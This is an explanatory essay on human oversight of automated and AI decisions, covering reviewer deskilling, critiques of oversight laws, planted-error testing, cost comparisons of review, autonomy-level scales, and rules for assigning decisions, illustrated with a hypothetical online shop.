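Few studies have yet measured whether people lose skill after they start working with AI. The best known covers four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, even though all the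 doctors were highly experienced. Patients and doctors were not assigned at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

Few people mind that accountants now add up long columns slowly, but losing a skill matters when the organisation relies on it for review or to keep working when the software stops. If the insurer's staff need ten minutes to settle a claim unaided, a day's claims would take 56 people, and it has 17. Its outage plan has to specify which claims will wait, and its reviewers need to settle some claims unaided every week to keep the skill.

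### Laws that require an overseer

Many laws rely on human oversight to make automated decisions acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made only by a machine, some require that officials be able to override it, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty software without fixing it.

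Suppose a city wants to use software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, but the software wrongly flags many honest claimants. Public opposition might stop a fully automatic version. If a caseworker has to confirm each flag, the city can say its staff make the decisions, and the vendor can say its product only gives advice. But the caseworker has four minutes per claim and confirms nearly every flag. When a newspaper finds a family who lost their income, the caseworker is the obvious person to blame.

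Green proposes to move the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process.

Research on automation bias supports Green's first point. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what governments would have done without the oversight rules. The rules did harm if governments would otherwise have dropped the faulty software, but if they would have used it with no person involved, even a weak reviewer gives claimants someone to appeal to. Green's proposal fits a city better than a private firm, which has no voters to ask. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make it possible for people to override their systems,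 which falls short of the evidence Green wants.

Anthropic, which sells agents and so benefits from lighter rules, similarly argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene.

### Designing review that works

The reply to Green is that these failures come largely from badly designed jobs. Organisations can redesign the jobs and measure whether the changes worked.

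Airports have long tested their screeners with planted errors. Software adds the image of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. The insurer could plant one wrong decision in every 50 claims. Each reviewer would see two or three a day, which would take about 2 percent of their time, and errors would no longer be something they almost never see. A planted error must have no effect if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's test changed only the text of the request, and nothing dangerous could run.

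Planted errors tend to make reviewers look better than they are, because whoever invents the errors will think of the obvious kinds. The insurer should copy real mistakes from its records and keep changing them. It also needs enough of them to estimate the catch rate. If reviewers catch 50 of 100, their true rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. That is precise enough to judge a team, but collecting 100 results for one person would take months.

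Giving reviewers fewer cases also helps, if they are the right cases. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, so its coding agent can show a complete plan that the user edits and approves once. Users reject plans far more often than single requests. This is encouraging, but they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and a sound plan can still contain a bad step. An insurer can send reviewers the claims on which the software is least certain or the loss would be largest. It should add a small random sample of the rest, because nobody would otherwise see the errors that the software makes with confidence.

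Another remedy is to make people judge before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Holmberg and colleagues point out that people still have to make sense of the machine's answer afterwards, working backwards from a conclusion they had no part in, and that their own first answer may bias them. They describe tools that avoid this by giving no recommendation. Some ask people questions about their reasoning, and others set out evidence for and against each possibility.

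Judging first also uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save. At ten minutes a claim, the insurer's six reviewers can handle 200 claims a day this way, but not 2,000. It therefore works only if the insurer chooses well which claims people review.

Adding a second reviewer is a common but less promising remedy. In *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) tested an arrangement in which an AI system makes a forecast, a planner may revise it, and a supervisor chooses between the two versions. The experimenters told supervisors how likely a planner's revision was to improve the forecast. When given one overall probability, supervisors were too optimistic and stayed too close to the average. Separate probabilities for upward and downward revisions, or for large and small ones, gave them more information, which they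 used more when the probabilities differed widely. A supervisor therefore needs a record of which past revisions helped, and an organisation with such a record could often apply it by formula.

Green considers some of these remedies, including judging first, and doubts that better design is enough. But planted errors are one way to produce the evidence Green wants agencies to show, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Good design still doesn't answer the objection that a city may be using software it should never have bought.

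### Comparing review with no review

Catching errors is only half of a reviewer's effect, because reviewers also change decisions that were right. Let e be the software's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, w the share of its right decisions that they spoil, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Review beats no review when:

e × d × L > (1 − e) × w × L + c

If the insurer's software gets 2 percent of claims wrong, it makes 40 errors a day. The table shows what 17 reviewers add, depending on how good they are. The lower catch rate is about that of the testers who saw dangerous commands.

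| Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Change in errors per day | Cost of review per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 18 fewer | $226 |
| 14% | 0.1% | 3.6 fewer | $1,120 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.4 fewer | $10,200 |
| 14% | 1% | 14 more | None avoided |

When errors are rare, a reviewer who corrects half of them can cancel nearly all of the benefit by wrongly changing one correct decision in a hundred. An organisation that measures only the share of errors caught will not see this.

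The insurer can measure the net effect of review with little extra work if it records the software's original decision on every claim. As in a silent trial, a senior colleague needs to judge only the claims on which the software and the reviewer disagreed. If 30 of the last 100 changes corrected an error and 70 created one, the insurer would have made 40 fewer errors without the reviewers. Planted errors then show how many mistakes the reviewers missed, and so how much the insurer could gain from better review.

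An insurer should keep a reviewer on a decision only if such a measurement shows that review gives better results than no review. If it doesn't, the insurer can redesign the reviewer's job and measure again, or give the claim to someone who decides without the software, provided that this person makes fewer costly errors. It can also let the software decide alone, but only if the software is good enough without a reviewer, and a finding that review doesn't help is not evidence of that. If neither the software nor the staff can settle a kind of claim acceptably, the insurer should stop using the software for it until one of them can.

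## Levels of autonomy and rules for assigning decisions

An insurer whose reviewers correct too few mistakes can change their role instead of removing them. The software could pay each claim unless a reviewer objects within an hour, or it could offer the reviewer three possible settlements. Researchers have drawn up scales of such arrangements since the 1970s, first for underwater vehicles and recently for AI agents. These scales describe how much a machine may do, but an organisation also needs a rule for choosing the right level for each decision. Several researchers published such a rule in 2026.

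### From ten levels to four stages

Sound takes about a second to travel a mile through water, so someone steering an underwater vehicle by acoustic signals from the surface sees the effect of each command late. It helps if the vehicle can do some things by itself. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten ways for a person and a computer to share such work. The table paraphrases the version that later researchers usually quote.

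| Level | What the computer does | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Person alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Advice |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Override |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | Full automation |
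| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | Full automation |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it sees fit | Full automation |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Full automation |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than most of the others because the software now acts if the person does nothing. How much control the person has at level 6 depends on the time allowed for a veto. An hour is plenty for one payment, but for 2,000 payments it makes level 6 hardly different from level 7. At level 9 the software controls what its overseers find out, so they can't audit it properly.

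Selective automation uses different levels of autonomy for different cases. The refund shop operates at level 7 for easy claims and level 1 for hard ones.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gives each its own level. The yoghurt order could have a high level at every stage except deciding, with a shelf sensor counting the pots, software forecasting sales, the dairy manager choosing the quantity and software sending the order.

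They also propose an order for choosing the levels. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and first checks how it affects people's workload, their awareness of what is going on, whether they stop checking the machine's work and whether they lose skill. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious its errors would be, and adjusts the levels again if necessary. According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), the recommended level under this model for high-stakes decisions is low or moderate at the deciding and acting stages, because a person who has to take over from a failed system may not have followed events.

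Putting people first makes sense in a cockpit, where the pilot has to cope when the system fails. It makes less sense for reordering a supermarket's yoghurt, where nobody needs to take over partway through, so error rates and the cost of staff time should come first. Even for cockpits and control rooms, the model may not predict what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with a colleague's criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want more research on real operating environments.

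### Cars and AI agents

The best-known scale today is for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, for example in a traffic jam, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. At level 3 the car does all the driving in limited conditions, and the driver takes over when asked. At level 4 the driver no longer has to be ready to take over in those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive itself without those limits.

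SAE International makes clear that the level belongs to the feature in use, so the same car may be at level 3 on a motorway and level 0 in a car park. Emergency braking doesn't count towards the level, so a level 0 car can still take the most urgent decision of a journey away from its driver. Danger doesn't rise or fall steadily with the level, since a level 3 car may have to hand control to an unprepared driver and a level 4 car mostly avoids this problem.

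*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's role. In its example, an agent helps someone research the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for searches or summaries. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the rest. At level 3 the agent leads and asks the user, as a consultant, for opinions and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or permission for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off switch.

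Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is and how much it can access. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little access. An agent that can use every system in a company but asks before each step has low autonomy and wide access. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this distinction, noting that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A payment to the wrong account is just as hard to recover if a clerk approved it. Lowering an agent's autonomy can therefore reduce the number of errors, but a cap or a hold is needed to limit the damage from each one.

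To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest giving an agent a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding help until it reaches a chosen score. The least help it needs determines its level. A weakness is that an agent can fail without help either because it is bad at the tasks or because its designers made it stop and ask permission, and it gets a lower level in both cases. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent operates. Giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting would invalidate the certificate.

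These scales are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3. A "level 3" system might be an equal partner, an agent that leads and asks questions, or, on the 1978 scale, a program that shortens a list of options. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) reduces the confusion by relating its five levels to ranges on the 1978 scale. A firm buying an agent should have the contract state what happens when nobody responds to the agent, since the level number alone doesn't specify that.

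None of the scales determines which level a decision should have. Feng and colleagues call their five levels descriptive rather than prescriptive, and a shop could build its refund agent at any of them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones, but someone must first choose the level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to a rule. It bases human oversight on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and would relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It doesn't specify how much risk is too much or how much evidence of reliability is enough.

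### Properties that cap the level

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a fuller rule, written for AI that builds, defends and attacks software. It has five levels, from 0, where a person does the work, to 4, where the machine acts alone. Five properties of an action set the highest level it may have:

- consequence, or how much harm a wrong action does;
- reversibility, or whether and how quickly someone can undo it;
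- time-criticality, or how long the decision can wait compared with the time a competent person needs to review it;
- verifiability, or whether something independent of the machine can check the result;
- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker can shape the inputs.

| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 4: machine acts alone | Little harm, fast automatic undo, an independent check and no exposure to attackers |
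| 3: machine acts within limits set beforehand, and a person can stop it | Undo or an independent check, and no time for a person to review; or only one condition for level 4 is missing |
| 2: person approves each action | Serious harm or no easy undo, and enough time for a proper review |
| 1: machine advises | No independent check, and either serious harm or exposure to attackers |

People always decide whether to change the goal, the limits or the model itself. The rule applies to individual actions, not to whole jobs or departments. A program that attacks an isolated copy of a system to find its weaknesses may work at level 3, but the same attack on the live system needs a person's approval each time. If an action is too urgent for review and falls outside the limits, the machine may not take it.

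Ghanem also gives a way to measure whether a check is independent, which is to divide the share of the software's own mistakes that the check misses by the share of mistakes planted by testers that it misses. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. If a checking program misses 30 percent of the software's mistakes but only 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. If the software gets 2 percent of cases wrong, errors in 0.6 percent of cases get past the checker, not the 0.2 percent that the planted mistakes suggest. In a 2026 experiment that Ghanem cites, taking the majority vote of three programs written by coding agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, although the programs' failures were far from independent.

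The rule's conditions for level 3 allow an urgent action that nobody can undo, as long as an independent check exists, even though Ghanem describes the level as covering reversible actions with limited consequences. A program that permanently deletes a customer's files after a reliable virus check would qualify. An organisation adopting the rule should require both a way to undo the action and an independent check when the harm could be serious.

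The properties also leave out whether a person would do better and what the person's time costs. Ghanem partly makes up for this by counting reviewers as oversight only if they have enough time, can do the task unaided, and catch planted mistakes.

### Autonomy earned through performance

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, gives more weight to the AI's past performance. It rates each kind of task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much an error would matter, and how well the AI has done on it so far. A matrix converts the ratings into one of four tiers. At tier 1 the AI assists, at tier 2 a person reviews everything it produces, at tier 3 a person checks a sample, and at tier 4 the AI works alone within limits and people handle exceptions.

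A well-defined, easily verified task with a long record of success gets tier 4 if errors matter little, tier 3 if they matter moderately and tier 2 if they matter a lot. An AI with no record on a task starts at tier 1, however capable it is at other tasks, and is not allowed to do the task if errors would be serious. Promotion takes at least three work cycles at tier 1, five at tier 2 and eight at tier 3. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it.

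Promoting an AI slowly and demoting it quickly is a sensible precaution when a team is in a hurry, but the team should count decisions with known results rather than cycles. If an AI writes one report per cycle, eight faultless reports are still consistent with a true error rate of about 31 percent. If it settles 5,000 claims per cycle, eight cycles produce 40,000 results, and the team probably had enough evidence after the first cycle.

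Demoting a machine immediately after a critical error penalizes systems that make many decisions. Suppose a machine makes one critical error per 10,000 decisions and a person makes ten. At 5,000 decisions per cycle, the machine will make a critical error about every second cycle. It will seldom go long enough without one to reach tier 4, and the team will keep returning work to people who make critical errors ten times as often. Pausing the machine after a critical error is reasonable, since the error may be the first sign of a fault, but whether to demote it should depend on how its error rate compares with the person's.

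The matrix also requires a person to review every result of a high-consequence task, however good the machine's record. This is a mistake if the reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

### Gates and scores

The bank Santander's AI research group has proposed a stricter rule. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, describe five gates that a job must pass in order:

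1. Automating it must bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent.
2. The loss of unwritten knowledge must score below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The loss of resilience, such as the ability to carry on when a system fails, must score below 0.70.
4. Exposure to regulation must score below 0.70.
5. Damage to trust among customers and staff must score below 0.70.

A job that fails any of the first three gates stays with a person. If it fails the fourth, AI does the work under human supervision, and if it fails the fifth, a person does it with AI's help. If a job passes all five, the weighted average of its four risks must also be below 0.60. This rules out a job that scores 0.65 on everything, which would narrowly pass every gate.

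Of the four examples, only entering invoices passes every test and is automated. Sorting urgent incidents fails on resilience (0.82), coaching managers fails on trust (0.83), and reviewing the design of software systems fails on unwritten knowledge (0.80). Automating any of the four would save 50 percent, so a rule based on cost alone would automate them all.

The gates have serious faults, though. None of the form's 40 questions covers how often the machine or the person is wrong. A firm can count better quality towards the 15 percent if it can put a price on it, but the rule would still let it replace accurate staff with inaccurate software if the software were cheap enough. The rule also applies to whole roles, although incident sorting involves many decisions, and only some of them may need a person.

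Even a gate can let through a job that the law requires a person to review. The regulation score weights a job's effect on customers, credit or sensitive data at 0.4, legal requirements at 0.4 and the cost of reversing the automation at 0.2. A job with no such effects can score at most 0.6, so it passes even when the law requires human review. This case will be rare, because such laws usually concern decisions that affect people, but a yes-or-no question about the law would remove the problem.

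Irons and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, scored tasks on 18 weighted criteria, such as complexity, uncertainty and whether workers enjoy the task. High stakes had three times the weight of complexity. Low totals favoured automation, middle totals favoured advice, and high totals favoured close collaboration. Among nine tasks from three scientific workflows, photographing museum specimens scored lowest, with 16 points. Three tasks tied for the highest score, 35, including choosing follow-up experiments for growing protein crystals.

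The ranking looks plausible, but the museum photographs were one of only three tasks that the raters marked as high-stakes, and low scores on other criteria outweighed that. The two raters gave opposite answers on about a fifth of the scores and settled them by discussion, so a different pair might have reached other totals. Irons and colleagues accept that some criteria, such as an ethical reason to keep a person involved, may override the rest.

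*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores AI agents in finance on possible harm (1 to 10), autonomy (1 to 5), and the tools they can use. The business line that owns the agent assigns the harm score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it, which makes the harm harder to understate. But an agent gets the lowest autonomy score if a person must approve every action, even when that person approves everything without looking.

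Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, use a simpler grid that rates tasks only by complexity and risk. They let AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks, make it a partner on harder ones, and have it argue against the person's decision on complex, high-risk ones. They conclude that people should never work entirely without AI, yet they cite a study of medical screening that found it best to avoid AI altogether for some patients at intermediate risk. Their grid also leaves out whether the person or the AI is better at the task, although this mattered most in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that they begin with.

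### When to use a veto

A weighted score lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Suppose a shop rates the decision to change a supplier's bank details from 0 (safe to automate) to 10 on five properties: 2 for private information, 1 for volatility, 9 for stakes, 7 for feedback delay and 10 for adversarial input. With equal weights, the score is 5.8, so a shop that automates everything below 6 would automate this decision, even though fraudsters write some of the requests. A rule against automating any decision that scores 9 or more for adversarial input would prevent this.

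Vetoes also have drawbacks. If each of five gates wrongly stops 10 percent of the decisions that a machine should make, and these mistakes are independent, the five gates together stop 41 percent of those decisions. A gate can also give opposite results for scores of 0.69 and 0.71, although two careful raters could easily differ by more than that. When a gate stops automation, the decision usually goes to a person without any test of whether the person does better.

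An organisation should reserve vetoes for problems that no saving can make up for, such as a legal requirement, or an irreversible error when there is no evidence of how often the machine makes it. For everything else, comparing expected costs is better than using pass/fail gates or scoring each factor from 1 to 10. Expected cost is also a weighted sum, but it weights error rates by amounts of money, and an organisation can measure both. Points from 1 to 10 don't correspond to anything measurable, so nobody can check whether stakes deserve three times the weight of complexity.

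Nobody has yet tested any of these rules against outcomes. Ghanem reports no experiment but states four hypotheses and what would refute them. One is that at high volume, checking a sample of a machine's actions catches more errors than approving each one. Bara leaves field studies to future work and calls the thresholds informed estimates. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing their gates with past automation decisions but have no results yet. Their examples are invented profiles. Irons and colleagues tried their score on real tasks but did not check whether the arrangement it recommended worked better than another.

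The experiments on new products show why such tests matter. A rule that leaves decisions about new products to people would have been right at the car-parts chains but wrong at the Chinese online retailer.

### Five decisions at an online shop

A hypothetical online shop sells household goods, pays its staff $30 an hour and has three warehouses. It has to assign five decisions: reordering a phone charger that sells about 30 a week, placing the first order for a new lamp, settling a $20 refund claim, changing a supplier's bank details, and closing a warehouse.

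| | Charger | Lamp | Refund | Bank details | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people may know that the software doesn't | Little | How the lamp sells elsewhere | Little | Whether the supplier has changed banks | Landlord's plans, which staff would move |
| Volatility | Mostly random | No history | Low, unless a batch is faulty | Few cases, no pattern | Lasting changes over years |
| Cost of an error | About $20 | Up to about $1,800 | $20, or a lost customer | $20,000 | Millions |
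| Can the shop undo it? | Yes, surplus sells in weeks | Partly, with discounts | Refusals yes, payments seldom | Seldom | Hardly |
| When it learns the result | Weeks | Months | Days for some refusals, never for most wrong payments | Weeks, when the real supplier complains | Years, and never clearly |
| Who gains from an error | Nobody obvious | The supplier | The customer | A fraudster | Managers of the other warehouses |

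Ghanem's rule concerns software security, but its conditions and Bara's matrix are general enough to try on these decisions. Both the rule and the matrix depend on what the shop counts as serious. The table assumes the software has a long, good record on chargers and bank details and a shorter one on refunds.

| Decision | Ghanem's rule | Bara's matrix | Arrangement chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | Software acts within limits | Software acts within limits | Full automation |
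| Lamp | Software advises | Software assists | Advice |
| Refund | Software advises | Software acts, staff check a sample | Selective automation |
| Bank details | Person approves | Person reviews | Advice, with a mandatory call |
| Warehouse | Software advises | No AI | Advice |

The charger is the easiest case. Weekly sales of 30 vary by about 5 or 6 through chance alone, and no planner can predict that. A two-minute review of an order costs $1, so it pays only if it prevents a $20 error in more than one order in 20. The shop should automate the order fully, with a cap of three weeks' normal sales so that a fault can't fill the warehouse. If the forecast is too high eight weeks in a row, a planner should look for the cause and correct the software's data. The shop should bring planners back only if a trial that randomly blocks some of their changes shows the changes save more than $1 an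 order.

For the lamp, the software can only estimate from similar products. If the shop buys 500 at $12 each and only 200 people want one, it has to sell 300 at half of what it paid and loses $1,800. An hour of a buyer's time costs $30, so it is worth having the buyer phone the supplier to ask how the lamp sells elsewhere. The supplier gains from a large order, so the buyer should ask for sales records or the right to return unsold lamps. A supplier who believes its own figures has less reason to refuse. The buyer should also write down an estimate before seeing the software's. Doing so takes little time overall because launches are rare.

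Ordering 150 lamps first and the rest two weeks later would avoid most of the loss, whoever chooses the quantity. After a couple of months of sales, the software can handle reorders. The evidence for leaving the first order to a buyer is weaker than for any of the other choices, because experiments on new products have had conflicting results. The shop should record the buyer's and the software's estimates for each launch and work out what each would have cost. If the software's estimates would have cost less after about 40 launches, it should set the first order too, using whatever sales records the suppliers provide.

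Under Ghanem's rule, a person would decide every $20 refund, because the customer supplies the evidence and the shop can't independently confirm that a vase is broken. If 5 percent of claims are false and staff catch all of them, each $5 check saves an average of $1, so checking would cost the shop far more than the fraud. Bara's matrix suits these refunds better, but staff would check claims only after the software had settled them, when refused customers may already have left.

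It is better for the software to pay any claim with less than a 25 percent chance of being false, since checking a claim costs $5 and saves at most $20. It should pass the rest to staff and never refuse a claim itself. If customers caught cheating lose an account worth $380 to them, randomly auditing just over 5 percent of claims is enough to deter them, at about 25 cents per claim. The audits also provide evidence for changing these rules. For example, if 30 percent of audited claims about one product are false, staff should check all claims about it. If many claims about a product are true, the product is probably faulty, but nobody will notice unless someone looks at the totals.

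When the shop gets a request to change a supplier's bank details, how it confirms the request matters more than whether a person handles it. Software can put the change on hold, but neither software nor staff should use the new details until someone has called the supplier on the number already on file.

A $10 call that catches 90 percent of false requests costs more than it saves if fewer than one request in 1,800 is false. But the shop shouldn't drop the calls as soon as its own records show a lower rate, because the calls may be deterring fraudsters. To justify a change, the shop would need to test the alternative by sending itself fake requests. If an automatic message to the supplier's existing address stops as many of them as the staff do, the software can handle the whole decision without the calls.

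A company closes a warehouse perhaps once in ten years, so neither the directors nor the software has a known error rate to use in the cost rule. A mistake would do enormous harm and be almost impossible to undo, and the staff who would lose their jobs have a strong claim to be heard by someone accountable for the decision. The directors should therefore decide, even though there is no evidence that they make such decisions well.

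The four stages can be divided between software and people. Software can gather delivery times and calculate the cost of closing each warehouse, the directors can decide, and software can then reroute the orders. Bara's matrix would ban AI from the whole process, which goes too far. Because the managers of the three warehouses have a stake in the answer, the software should take its figures from payroll records and courier invoices, not from the managers' reports. The directors can also make the decision easier to reverse by sending all orders through the other two warehouses for two months before they give up the lease.

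Better software alone wouldn't be a reason for a shop with three warehouses to automate this decision, because the shop would never collect enough evidence to check the software. A company that opens and closes hundreds of parcel lockers a year can compare the software's predictions with what happened at each site, try the software on a random share of sites, and hand over the decision if the software does better than the staff.
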